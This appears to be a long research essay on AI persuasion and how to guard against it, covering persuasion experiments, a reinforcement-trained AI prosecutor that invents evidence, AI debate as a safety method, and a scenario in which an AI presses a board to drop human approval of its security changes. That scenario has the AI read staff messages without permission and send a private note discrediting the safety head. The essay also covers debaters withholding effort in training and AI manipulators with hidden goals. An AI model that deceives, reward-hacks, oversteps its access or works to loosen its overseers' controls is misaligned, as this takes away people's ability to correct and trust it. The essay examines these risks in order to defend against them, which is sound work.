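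The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about people who decide right after listening, because a signature or verdict remains after the belief behind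 it has faded.

The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers and had little at stake. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which probably slowed them down. In speech, both sides would have to talk at a pace the listener could follow, so the AI's advantage might shrink.

### More claims, and more false ones

People who learn new facts often should change their minds, so persuading someone is not the same as misleading him. The accuracy of what AI systems say therefore matters as much as its effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. It checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

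About 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims by a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were false. The average system made between five and six, of which 16 percent were false. A listener therefore heard between six and seven false claims per conversation from the most persuasive systems and about one from the average system.

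The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that tries to make as many points as possible runs out of true ones. If so, an honest AI could be just as persuasive if it had enough accurate material. But listeners do little to reward honesty. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

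As in the earlier example of a listener who misreads evidence, the harm depends on how often false claims lead to a wrong decision. The experiments can't measure this, because policy questions have no agreed right answer.

People often worry that AI systems will tailor arguments to each listener's personality. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether this makes the arguments more persuasive. It cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than half a point on average.

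### Labels and challenges

Bentham would have relied on warnings, and the obvious one here is a label saying that an AI wrote the message. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-known policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

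The messages raised support by almost ten points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. The margin of error rules out the label reducing the messages' effect by more than about two points compared with no label. However, older readers reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The messages were short essays on subjects about which few people had firm views, so a label might matter more in a long conversation or on a familiar issue.

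Labeling a message as AI-written might even make people more receptive to it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read arguments against their own views. They were more open to the arguments if they thought an AI had written them, partly because they assumed that an AI has no wish to persuade. That assumption is false in the cases where a warning is needed. A judge's instruction can identify the weakness in a piece of evidence, but a label only identifies who wrote the message.

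A listener can also question the AI, much as a lawyer cross-examines a witness. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it gave more statistics supporting the same conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but usually defended its original answer. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and conclude that having a human check the output is not enough.

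The study's evidence is weaker than its name suggests. Downes, a commentator on education technology, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, we can't tell whether GPT-4 was being stubborn or reasonably defending its answer. Accounts of the study's size also differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, which may include people who never challenged the AI. Still, the study identifies a real weakness in questioning an AI about its own answer. A lawyer cross-examining a witness has prepared and has other evidence to confront him with, while the consultants had to rely on the AI for much of the information they needed to challenge it.

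### Why good arguments are hard to find and easy to accept

Even a listener who checks every statement may miss what the speaker left out. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz 2024) uses the mathematics of computation to explain why. In its model, a persuader knows a list of true facts and wants a listener to become, say, at least 90 percent sure of a claim. The persuader chooses which facts to reveal, and the listener updates correctly on those. The persuader's problem is to find a selection that makes the listener sure enough.

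A listener can quickly check a selection of facts by combining them and calculating how probable the claim is given those facts. Finding a persuasive selection can be much harder, because each fact can change what the others imply, and 30 facts allow more than a billion selections. Wojtowicz proved that the problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that always solves such problems quickly, and most doubt that one exists.

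Suppose a prosecutor must rule out 20 innocent explanations. Each fact he could reveal rules out several of them but also gives the jury a little reason to doubt his case, so he wants a small group of facts that together rule out all 20. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete. Wojtowicz's published proof starts from a different problem and mistakenly assumes that if no element belongs to every set in a group, then no two of the sets overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample. But the prosecutor's problem fits Wojtowicz's definition of persuasion, so it gives another proof of the same theorem.

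A quick check shows the listener only that the chosen facts support the claim. To learn whether the omitted facts would reverse the conclusion, she would have to do a search like the persuader's. A busy official could confirm every sentence in an AI's memo and still be misled, because the AI had time to try thousands of selections of facts and she didn't.

The theorem is about the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for instance when each fact simply points for or against the claim. AI systems have no known shortcut for the hard cases, though they make searching much cheaper than it is for a team of lawyers. The listener in the model never asks why the persuader chose these facts, unlike the investor in the earlier model of anecdotes.

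### An AI prosecutor under rules

Another approach is to restrict how the AI may persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of 1,221 criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. One AI played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. Another played the juror and stated a probability of guilt after each of the prosecutor's three arguments. A neutral juror started at a 50 percent probability of guilt and a sceptical one at 10 percent.

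The researchers permitted 31 tactics and forbade 11. The forbidden tactics included inventing or distorting evidence, presenting hearsay as part of the record, misstating the burden of proof, impersonating the court and telling the juror what to believe. The rules were looser than a court's because they allowed appeals to fear and anger, time pressure and playing to what the juror already believed.

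Wei and colleagues first trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability by 49 points on average and the larger one by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, leaving the juror about 96 percent sure of guilt on average across the 100 trials set aside for testing. The number of invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, one trained model, acting as prosecutor, cited surveillance video from a pub in a trial that took place before 1914.

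They then tried several remedies:

- **Stating the rules.** Listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6 percent for the smaller model and 14 percent for the larger one. Further training for persuasion soon wiped out the gain. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was forbidden just before they used it.
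- **Good examples.** Training the models first on arguments that broke no rules reduced the number of forbidden tactics by between 16 and 45 percent. Examples from a stronger model worked better than the model's own for the smaller model but worse for the larger one. This effect also faded as the models continued to train for persuasion.
- **Teaching them to spot inventions.** The models became almost perfect at recognising invented facts but used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
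- **Penalties.** Subtracting points from the reward for each forbidden tactic reduced the number of tactics by more than half. When the models also started from the stronger model's examples, the reduction was 72 percent for the smaller one and 61 percent for the larger.

The penalties made training less effective at producing persuasive prosecutors. Without penalties, training had raised the smaller model's effect on the juror by three quarters and more than doubled the larger one's. With penalties but no examples, it raised the models' effect by about a quarter. That reduction is acceptable if the lost persuasiveness came from invented evidence.

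The penalty for each forbidden tactic equaled the reward for a 30-point rise in the juror's belief. It applied once per tactic, however often the prosecutor used it, so after inventing one fact, the prosecutor could invent five more without further penalty. The penalty also applied only to tactics that an AI auditor noticed. The auditor agreed with human reviewers on 95 percent of judgments in a sample of 30 trials, but a prosecutor that trains against an auditor may learn tactics that the auditor misses.

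The experiment exaggerates how well lying works. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to question the pub video. There was no defence lawyer to question it, and no human took part as a juror. The results are therefore a poor guide to how real jurors would react. They are still good evidence that a written rule does little when an advocate is rewarded for breaking it. Limits on lawyers' closing arguments are also weakly enforced, which raises the same concern.

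### AI debate

The prosecutor in that experiment had no opponent. *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems defend rival answers to a question and take turns criticising each other. A human judge decides which has given the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is usually harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

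"AI Safety via Debate" supported this with a mathematical analogy. A judge with limited time can check a solution that someone supplies, which covers problems like Wojtowicz's. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a class of problems that computer scientists believe is much larger, because the debaters would lead him to the one step on which they disagree. The paper also reports a small test in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89 percent when two debaters chose them.

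Tests with more realistic questions have had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for rival answers to hard questions about a text, followed by counter-arguments, but neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments helped people answer correctly. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after hearing a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

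Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with AI debaters in 2024. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. The pattern in the Old Bailey experiment was the opposite, and the contrast suggests that persuasive skill does less harm when both sides have it.

But in both studies, debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of questions in 2024, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate always beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned answer. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed. Debate may therefore work best where it most resembles a trial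 with authenticated exhibits. This resemblance to a trial has led to a proposal to borrow courts' rules of evidence for AI debates.

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched how a developer might use debate in a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They imagined an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. Their argument holds only if the system is good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors. They presented the sketch as a guide to the problems researchers still have to solve, not as proof that debate works.

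One weakness of debate is the obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater offers an argument with, say, 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. If it picks a random step for the judge to check, it has a one in a hundred chance of exposing the error. This undermines the hope that lies are easy to refute. A 2025 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offers a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain assumptions, but researchers still have to show that those assumptions hold in practice.

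The system might also avoid trying its best arguments during training, so that the training never rewards it for them. If judges keep making the same mistake, training will teach debaters to exploit it. A system that is honest 999 times in 1,000 is safe only if no single answer matters too much. One false result among many experiments may do little damage, but a false answer about whether to remove a safeguard could be disastrous.

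### How persuasive a powerful AI could become

Researchers disagree about how much worse the problem could get. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Some AI safety researchers fear that powerful AI systems with goals of their own could talk a developer's staff into almost anything, such as loosening security or ignoring a warning sign. Scammers and cult leaders have persuaded ordinary people to ruin their lives, so people's resistance to persuasion has limits. An AI could spend thousands of hours with the same few people, learn what persuades each of them and coordinate what its copies tell them. Staff might also depend on it for the facts they would need to check its claims.

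Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to demonstrate the danger in 2002. In typed conversations, he played an AI locked in a computer, and the other person played a guard who had insisted he would never let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to let him out in the first two games and in one of three later ones. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether his arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real AI.

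The opposing view is that such a system would resemble a technical adviser with a conflict of interest. A company would mostly ask it which experiment to run or whether a test result looked sound, so a plea for its freedom would seem suspicious. It would be more effective to slant its answers, as an engineer who stood to profit from a particular supplier might. Organisations already deal with biased advisers by getting second opinions, running their own tests and keeping some decisions away from them.

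The experiments on persuasion weakly support the second view for now. AI systems beat champions by several points, mainly by supplying more information, and the effect had largely faded within months. Nothing in the results looks like mind control. But each conversation lasted minutes, and the AI systems had no long relationship with the listener and no control over the listener's other sources of information, so the experiments did not test the conditions that matter most to people who expect extreme persuasion.

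A biased adviser could still do serious damage. If a company follows its AI's advice on 200 technical questions a year, and bias makes just one answer in 20 wrong, the company will make ten bad decisions a year, and these might not look strange. The studies of expert testimony suggest that people without the relevant training would have trouble identifying them, and a second opinion from a copy of the same AI might have the same bias.

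## A listening policy built from the legal rules

A company that depends on an AI adviser needs protection against advice that is persuasive but wrong. It could adopt a listening policy, a rule fixed in advance about which arguments a decision-maker will receive, from whom and in what form. Courts have had such rules for centuries, and one proposal in AI safety would apply them to AI debate.

The proposal starts from the similarity between an AI debate and a trial, which both have high stakes, two opposing sides and a person who must decide which side is right. Election debates also have high stakes, but they have fewer restrictions and, in the proposer's view, aim more at political theatre than at truth. Courts have long dealt with misleading arguments, so AI developers could use the exclusionary rules as a list of things to watch for, such as appeals to character, second-hand statements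 and past convictions, and train debaters to avoid them. Alternatively, a mediator could remove any argument that breaks the rules before the judge sees it.

A commenter asked why anyone should think the rules had evolved towards truth. The rules might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. The proposer replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, which explains the very low bar for relevance and most of the exceptions, which allow for flaws in human reasoning. The legal system mostly pursues its other goals by other means, such as time limits on lawsuits and the high standard of proof in criminal cases. Privileges do serve those other goals, but judges interpret them narrowly because they get in the way of the truth.

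This answers the doubt about the rules' purpose better than the doubt about whether they work. Even if rule-makers have wanted accurate verdicts for three centuries, they may not have learned which rules produce them, because courts seldom find out that a verdict was wrong. Mock jurors discount hearsay, even though the hearsay rule is the most elaborate, and they often miss flaws in scientific evidence, as do many judges. So the legal rules are informed guesses about what misleads people, and a developer would have to test each one on AI debaters. The suppression rule and the protection for settlement offers don't aim at accuracy, but they may still be useful to a developer who wants to change how an AI behaves.

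### Training the debaters or screening what they say

In Wei and colleagues' work on an AI prosecutor, stating the rules did little when training rewarded breaking them, and penalties did more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a much simpler restriction at Google DeepMind. They trained one model as both a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and a critic, which tried to convince a weaker AI judge that the solver was wrong. With no length limit, the critic's replies grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers.

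A limit of up to 150 words, backed by a penalty, fixed this. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. The solver reached 74.7 percent accuracy, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. The limit also stopped the critic from explaining some points clearly, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is easier to enforce than a ban on misleading arguments, because software can count words but someone has to recognise a misleading argument.

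Some researchers already give AI debaters rules that resemble evidence law. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) warned debaters of deductions for unverified evidence, for repeating arguments and for citing the same source in every round. But it also told them that winning mattered more than absolute honesty, and to use what they knew about the judge to their advantage. Lawyers also try to win under rules, but they can lose their licences for inventing evidence.

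*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of the mediator. In the study, 120 people discussed four decisions with an AI: which job candidate to choose, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board and how to invest some money. In two of the four conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything.

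The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The reduction was largest in the investment task, at 45 percentage points, and smallest in the hiring task, at 19. In the board task it was 38. The warden also made honest advisers less successful, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, it too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the board task, however, people with an honest adviser chose the better strategy more often when the warden was there.

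A warden works more like a judge's instruction than like exclusion, because the listener hears everything and also hears what may be wrong with it. That may be why wardens helped when labels saying "an AI wrote this" did not. In simulations where AI systems stood in for the users, manipulators succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with no warden, 13.5 percent with a warden no more capable than the user, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens. Nobody had trained the manipulator to get past a warden, so one with that training would probably succeed more often.

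### A request to a board

Suppose a company's AI system maintains its security software, and an engineer must approve every change the system makes. The AI asks the board to drop this requirement because it delays urgent repairs. The head of safety opposes the request.

The AI reports that an engineer, whom it won't name, told it that approval had held up a critical repair for nine days. This is hearsay from a declarant the board can't identify. Like Canadian judges, the board can ask whether the hearsay is necessary and whether anyone can test it. If the repair log would show the delay, the board doesn't need the engineer's account, and someone the AI doesn't control should fetch the log. If only the engineer knows about the delay, an outside lawyer could interview him in confidence. If that isn't possible, the board should disregard the report. If the engineer exists, is right and is too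 frightened to talk even to the lawyer, the board will keep an approval rule that is causing dangerous delays.

The AI also tells a moving story about a hospital whose computers failed while a repair waited for approval, forcing surgeons to postpone a frightened child's operation. Under Rule 403, as the Supreme Court applied it in Old Chief's case, a judge would ask whether less inflammatory evidence proves the same point. The board should ask for a single page showing how many repairs waited, for how long and with what results. It should also count the faulty changes that engineers caught, which the AI has no reason to mention. If the request was sound, the board loses hardly any information this way, but it may lose some sense of urgency, because numbers can make a real harm feel smaller than it is.

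The AI also offers a 300-page proof that its changes can never open a security hole, which no member of the board can follow. The rule for expert evidence fits here, as does draft Rule 707, because the AI has offered machine output without an expert. The members don't need to understand the proof. If it is in a formal language, software can check every step. But the software can't tell whether the proof describes the company's real computers. This question corresponds to Rule 702's requirement that an expert apply a sound method reliably to the case. An independent expert has to check it, and may not be able to. *The Limits of AI Safety via Debate* says that people who can't judge a claim directly need it broken down into parts they can check in a reasonable time, and that some claims may not break down that way. If nobody can check the proof, the board should set it aside. If the proof was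 correct, the company keeps paying for unnecessary approvals until someone can confirm it.

The AI's best evidence is a set of staff messages, which it had no permission to read, showing that engineers approve most changes without opening them. The suppression rule is the closest match. The board should refuse to count the messages in favour of the request and find out how the AI got them. If the request succeeded because of them, the company might later train its systems on a record in which unauthorised reading had helped an AI get what it asked for. Ignoring the messages completely would be reckless, though, because they suggest that the approvals protect nobody. The board can order its own audit and use the result to make engineers review changes properly. If the messages are accurate and the approvals can't be made to work, this policy leaves the company with a useless procedure for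 a while longer.

Finally, the AI sends the chair a private note claiming that the head of safety opposes the request only to protect her own job. This is an ex parte contact. The chair should not reply, and should disclose the note and let the other side answer, as a judge must. Disclosure does almost no harm if the argument was sound, since the board still hears it. It could be harmful if the note contained something dangerous to reveal, such as evidence that the head of safety was sabotaging the software. The company could name an outside person in advance to receive such accusations, just as courts allow private contact in emergencies.

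In most of these cases the board rejects the form in which the AI made its point but gets the substance another way, so the policy usually only delays a sound request. This works only if the members can judge the substance once they have the log, the audit, the expert's report and the reply from the head of safety. If they can't, they may do better to refuse every such request without reading it.

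### When to refuse everything

The choice depends on how often the board makes each kind of mistake and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, using invented rates, that the board receives 100 requests to lift safety restrictions, and granting 10 of them would be right. After a full hearing, it accepts 90 percent of the right requests and 40 percent of the wrong ones. A filter made from rules like those above would pass 80 percent of the right requests and 25 percent of the wrong ones, and the board would accept the requests it hears at the same rates as before. Let M be the harm from failing to grant a right request and L the harm from accepting a wrong one.

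On average, the filter passes 8 of the 10 right requests and the board accepts 7.2 of those, so together they miss 2.8. The filter also passes 22.5 of the 90 wrong requests, and the board accepts 9 of those.

| Policy | Right requests missed | Wrong requests accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 10 | 0 | 10M |
| Filter, then hear | 2.8 | 9 | 2.8M + 9L |
| Hear all | 1 | 36 | M + 36L |

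Filtering is better than refusing everything if 2.8M + 9L is less than 10M, which is true when M is more than 1.25L. Hearing everything is better than filtering if M + 36L is less than 2.8M + 9L, which is true when M is more than 15L. The board should therefore refuse everything when M is below 1.25L, filter when it is between 1.25L and 15L, and hear everything when it is above 15L.

Each threshold is the ratio of wrong to right requests among those that would persuade the board. Of the requests that would pass the filter and persuade the board, 7.2 are right and 9 are wrong, so hearing them is worthwhile only if missing a right one is at least 1.25 times as bad as accepting a wrong one. Of the requests that the filter stops but that would have persuaded the board, 1.8 are right and 27 are wrong, so the threshold is 15.

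For many safety restrictions, M is much smaller than L. If wrongly keeping the approvals would slow the company for a few weeks, and wrongly dropping them would let an attacker into every customer's computers, the board should refuse to listen. Without a filter, it should refuse whenever M is below 4L, so the filter makes listening reasonable in more cases.

Suppose a more persuasive AI gets the board to accept 80 percent of wrong requests instead of 40, and nothing else changes. The filtered policy then accepts 18 wrong requests and the open one accepts 72, so both thresholds double, to 2.5L and 30L. If independent checks cut the acceptance rate for wrong requests to 10 percent, the thresholds fall to about 0.3L and 3.75L. A board should therefore listen less as its AI becomes more persuasive, unless the AI's requests also become more often right or the board gets better at checking them.

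The figure of 10 right requests in 100 matters at least as much and is the hardest to know. If only 1 in 100 were right, both thresholds would be eleven times as high.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the mistakes that AI judges made in 20 test settings. In 14 of them, at least 70 percent of the mistakes were endorsements of a wrong answer, though one weak judge's errors split more evenly. The imaginary board's mistakes in open hearings are more lopsided (36 of 37 are wrong acceptances), mostly because nine in ten requests are wrong.

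The warden experiment provides rates for people. Suppose they would follow honest advice 90 percent of the time without a warden, and so 81.4 percent with one. Out of 100 requests in the same proportions as before, they would miss 1.86 right requests and accept about 27 wrong ones with the warden, compared with 1 and about 59 without it. Refusing everything would be best when M is below about 3.4L, and using the warden would be best from there up to about 37L. The warden loses fewer right requests than the invented filter, but it lets through three times as many wrong ones. The participants were paid to make pretend decisions online, so a real board's rates could be quite different.

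A board could instead announce in advance how many requests it will grant, as the foundation does with its quota of 20 grants, but a quota is hard to defend when each restriction guards against a different danger.

### Where the comparison with courts may fail

Whoever screens an AI's arguments has to look at them, as a trial judge does with evidence, and may be easier to sway than the board. If the screener is another AI, flattery and false credentials may work on it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), by researchers at Oxford and Stanford, reports that AI systems making medical decisions changed their answers in about 10 percent more cases when a senior clinician pressed them than when a medical student did so in the same words. A plausible opinion could also move them away from a correct answer, even when the researchers had made it up to support a wrong one.

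One response is to give the people who listen no power to act. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* recommends that only a few designated staff, whom it calls "model whisperers", talk to newly trained systems. They could not write code or change anyone's access. They would work in pairs, with one approving the AI's messages before the other saw them. A weaker model might reword what the AI wrote, and the staff would at first receive only text, in short sessions. Much like a court, the plan separates the person who hears everything from the person who decides.

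But the whisperers still have to tell the people with power something. The plan assumes that an AI can't persuade one person in a way that lets her persuade another just as well. This is reasonable for charm or flattery, which probably don't survive being retold, but less reasonable for a misleading selection of true facts, which she can repeat word for word. Having a weaker model reword the argument has the same limit. The plan therefore protects better against emotional manipulation than against cherry-picking.

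Another difficulty is that courts developed their categories from experience with human advocates. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI persuader would be more like a trusted adviser who is nearly always right than the salesman people imagine. In its example, a politician's AI tries to make him distrust a colleague who has advised him for years. Over a month, the AI raises concerns, the chief of staff mentions that the colleague has been absent, a think tank publishes unflattering graphs, and voters send angry emails. Most of this comes from the AI or from people relying on it. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available.

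A judge who looked at each of these items alone might admit them all. The damage comes from the politician having no source of information that the AI hasn't influenced. A court would recognise that problem, since it tells jurors to avoid outside information about the case, and it can control much of what they hear for a few weeks. A board can't control its members' information that way for years, but it could at least decide which records and advisers the AI must never touch.

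Arguments can also mislead through style alone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters had instructions to stick to the story's facts. In most debates, one side also used one of four tricks: fixing an early impression, using needless jargon, committing logical fallacies or writing at greater length. Together the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect of each trick alone was too uncertain to establish. The study also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in a typical debate might be smaller.

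Only about 30 percent of the participants could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48 percent, compared with 63 percent of the others). The order of speaking mattered more than the tricks. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Rules about hearsay or character would not have prevented any of this. A board could reduce the effect of order by giving half its members the arguments in reverse order. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from proposals for courtroom judges, so that people would have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before choosing. In their study, people who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is only a correlation,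 and it may reflect that more careful readers were more likely to notice the physical evidence.

Fixed rules also give persuaders a reason to look for ways around them. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate with a market whose customers misjudge what they want. Competition makes sellers good at supplying whatever customers will buy, and it makes skilled debaters good at finding whatever will persuade the judge. If a biased judge finds some false arguments convincing, good debaters will use them. Lawyers took years to develop the reptile method to get around the limits on closing arguments. An AI trained against a rule could find a way around it much sooner, and American courts take years to change a rule.

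A board can change its rules faster than that, but it shouldn't change them whenever the AI gives a good reason, or they won't protect against reasons that only sound good. It could review them at set times, without the AI's help, and keep them fixed in between. It could also keep the details of its filter secret, which courts can't do with the rules of evidence, but then an honest AI wouldn't know which arguments to leave out or which records to collect.

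Courts also rely on an opponent who wants to expose the other side's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its experiments, 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading AI arguments. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Reading a single AI expert, which might be arguing for either answer, left the share about the same (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). But the researchers had assigned one AI in each debate to defend the truth, and outside the laboratory there may be no one on that side.

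In the board's case the head of safety takes it, but she may depend on the AI for the logs and tests. A second AI could help her if it had access to the evidence and would try to expose the first, but neither is certain. It might share the first one's goals or blind spots. The board also can't safely hand the decision to a weaker AI that it trusts more. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI judges no consistent benefit. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be chance.

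Having several members on the board doesn't solve this either. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes that juries should judge AI debates, but warns that they help only if the jurors' mistakes are largely unrelated. If five members each have a 60 percent chance of being right and err independently, a majority is right 68 percent of the time. If an argument exploits a bias they all share, so that each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single member.

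Finally, a policy of refusal can shut out a true warning. An AI that has discovered an attack may have to report it using an unnamed source, an alarming story and files it wasn't supposed to open. If acting on a false warning wastes one day on an inspection, and ignoring a true one leads to 100 days of repairs, M is 100L and, by the calculation, the board should hear everything. The policy should be strict about requests to loosen a restriction and lenient about warnings that lead only to more checking. The board has to sort messages by what it would do in response, not by how they sound, because a manipulator could present "switch off the faulty monitoring system" as a warning. It should also keep a record of what it refused, as courts do with offers of proof, and ask outsiders to examine a sample later. Over time this would replace some of the invented rates with real ones.

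### A well-meaning AI that is wrong

The dangers discussed so far mostly come from an AI with bad motives, but an AI that sincerely wants to help could also persuade people of a mistaken view. This is most worrying for questions whose answers are hard to check, especially moral ones. Suppose a developer tries to make its AI better at moral philosophy by training it on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. This rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be the correct ones. The AI could end up with appealing but badly mistaken principles and convince its developers, governments and the public to adopt them permanently.

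Rules against concealment or improper access would not catch this AI, because it would have nothing to hide. The law of hearsay is a better model, since it guards against four dangers, only one of which is lying. But cross-examination works on an honest witness who is mistaken because there are facts to ask about, such as whether the street lamp was on. Someone who doubts a moral principle has few such facts to ask about.

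One suggestion is to train AI systems to be bad at defending mistakes. Developers would use questions with provable answers and penalise the AI whenever it convinced people of something false, hoping the habit would carry over to questions nobody can check. The person who suggested this doubts that this particular method would work, and the AI might learn to be careful only where someone can catch it.

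The board's calculation doesn't depend on motive, so it also applies to honest mistakes. Suppose the AI means well and 90 of its 100 requests are right, while the other rates stay the same. After filtering, the board accepts 64.8 right requests and one wrong one. It should still refuse everything if accepting a wrong request does more than about 65 times as much harm as missing a right one. Adopting a mistaken moral principle forever could easily be that much worse than adopting a correct one late. Instead of refusing, the board, or a government in its place, could reduce L by trying the change on a small scale for a limited time. For example, it could drop the approvals for one minor program for a month, have engineers check every change afterwards, and restore the approvals if the AI turns out to have been wrong.
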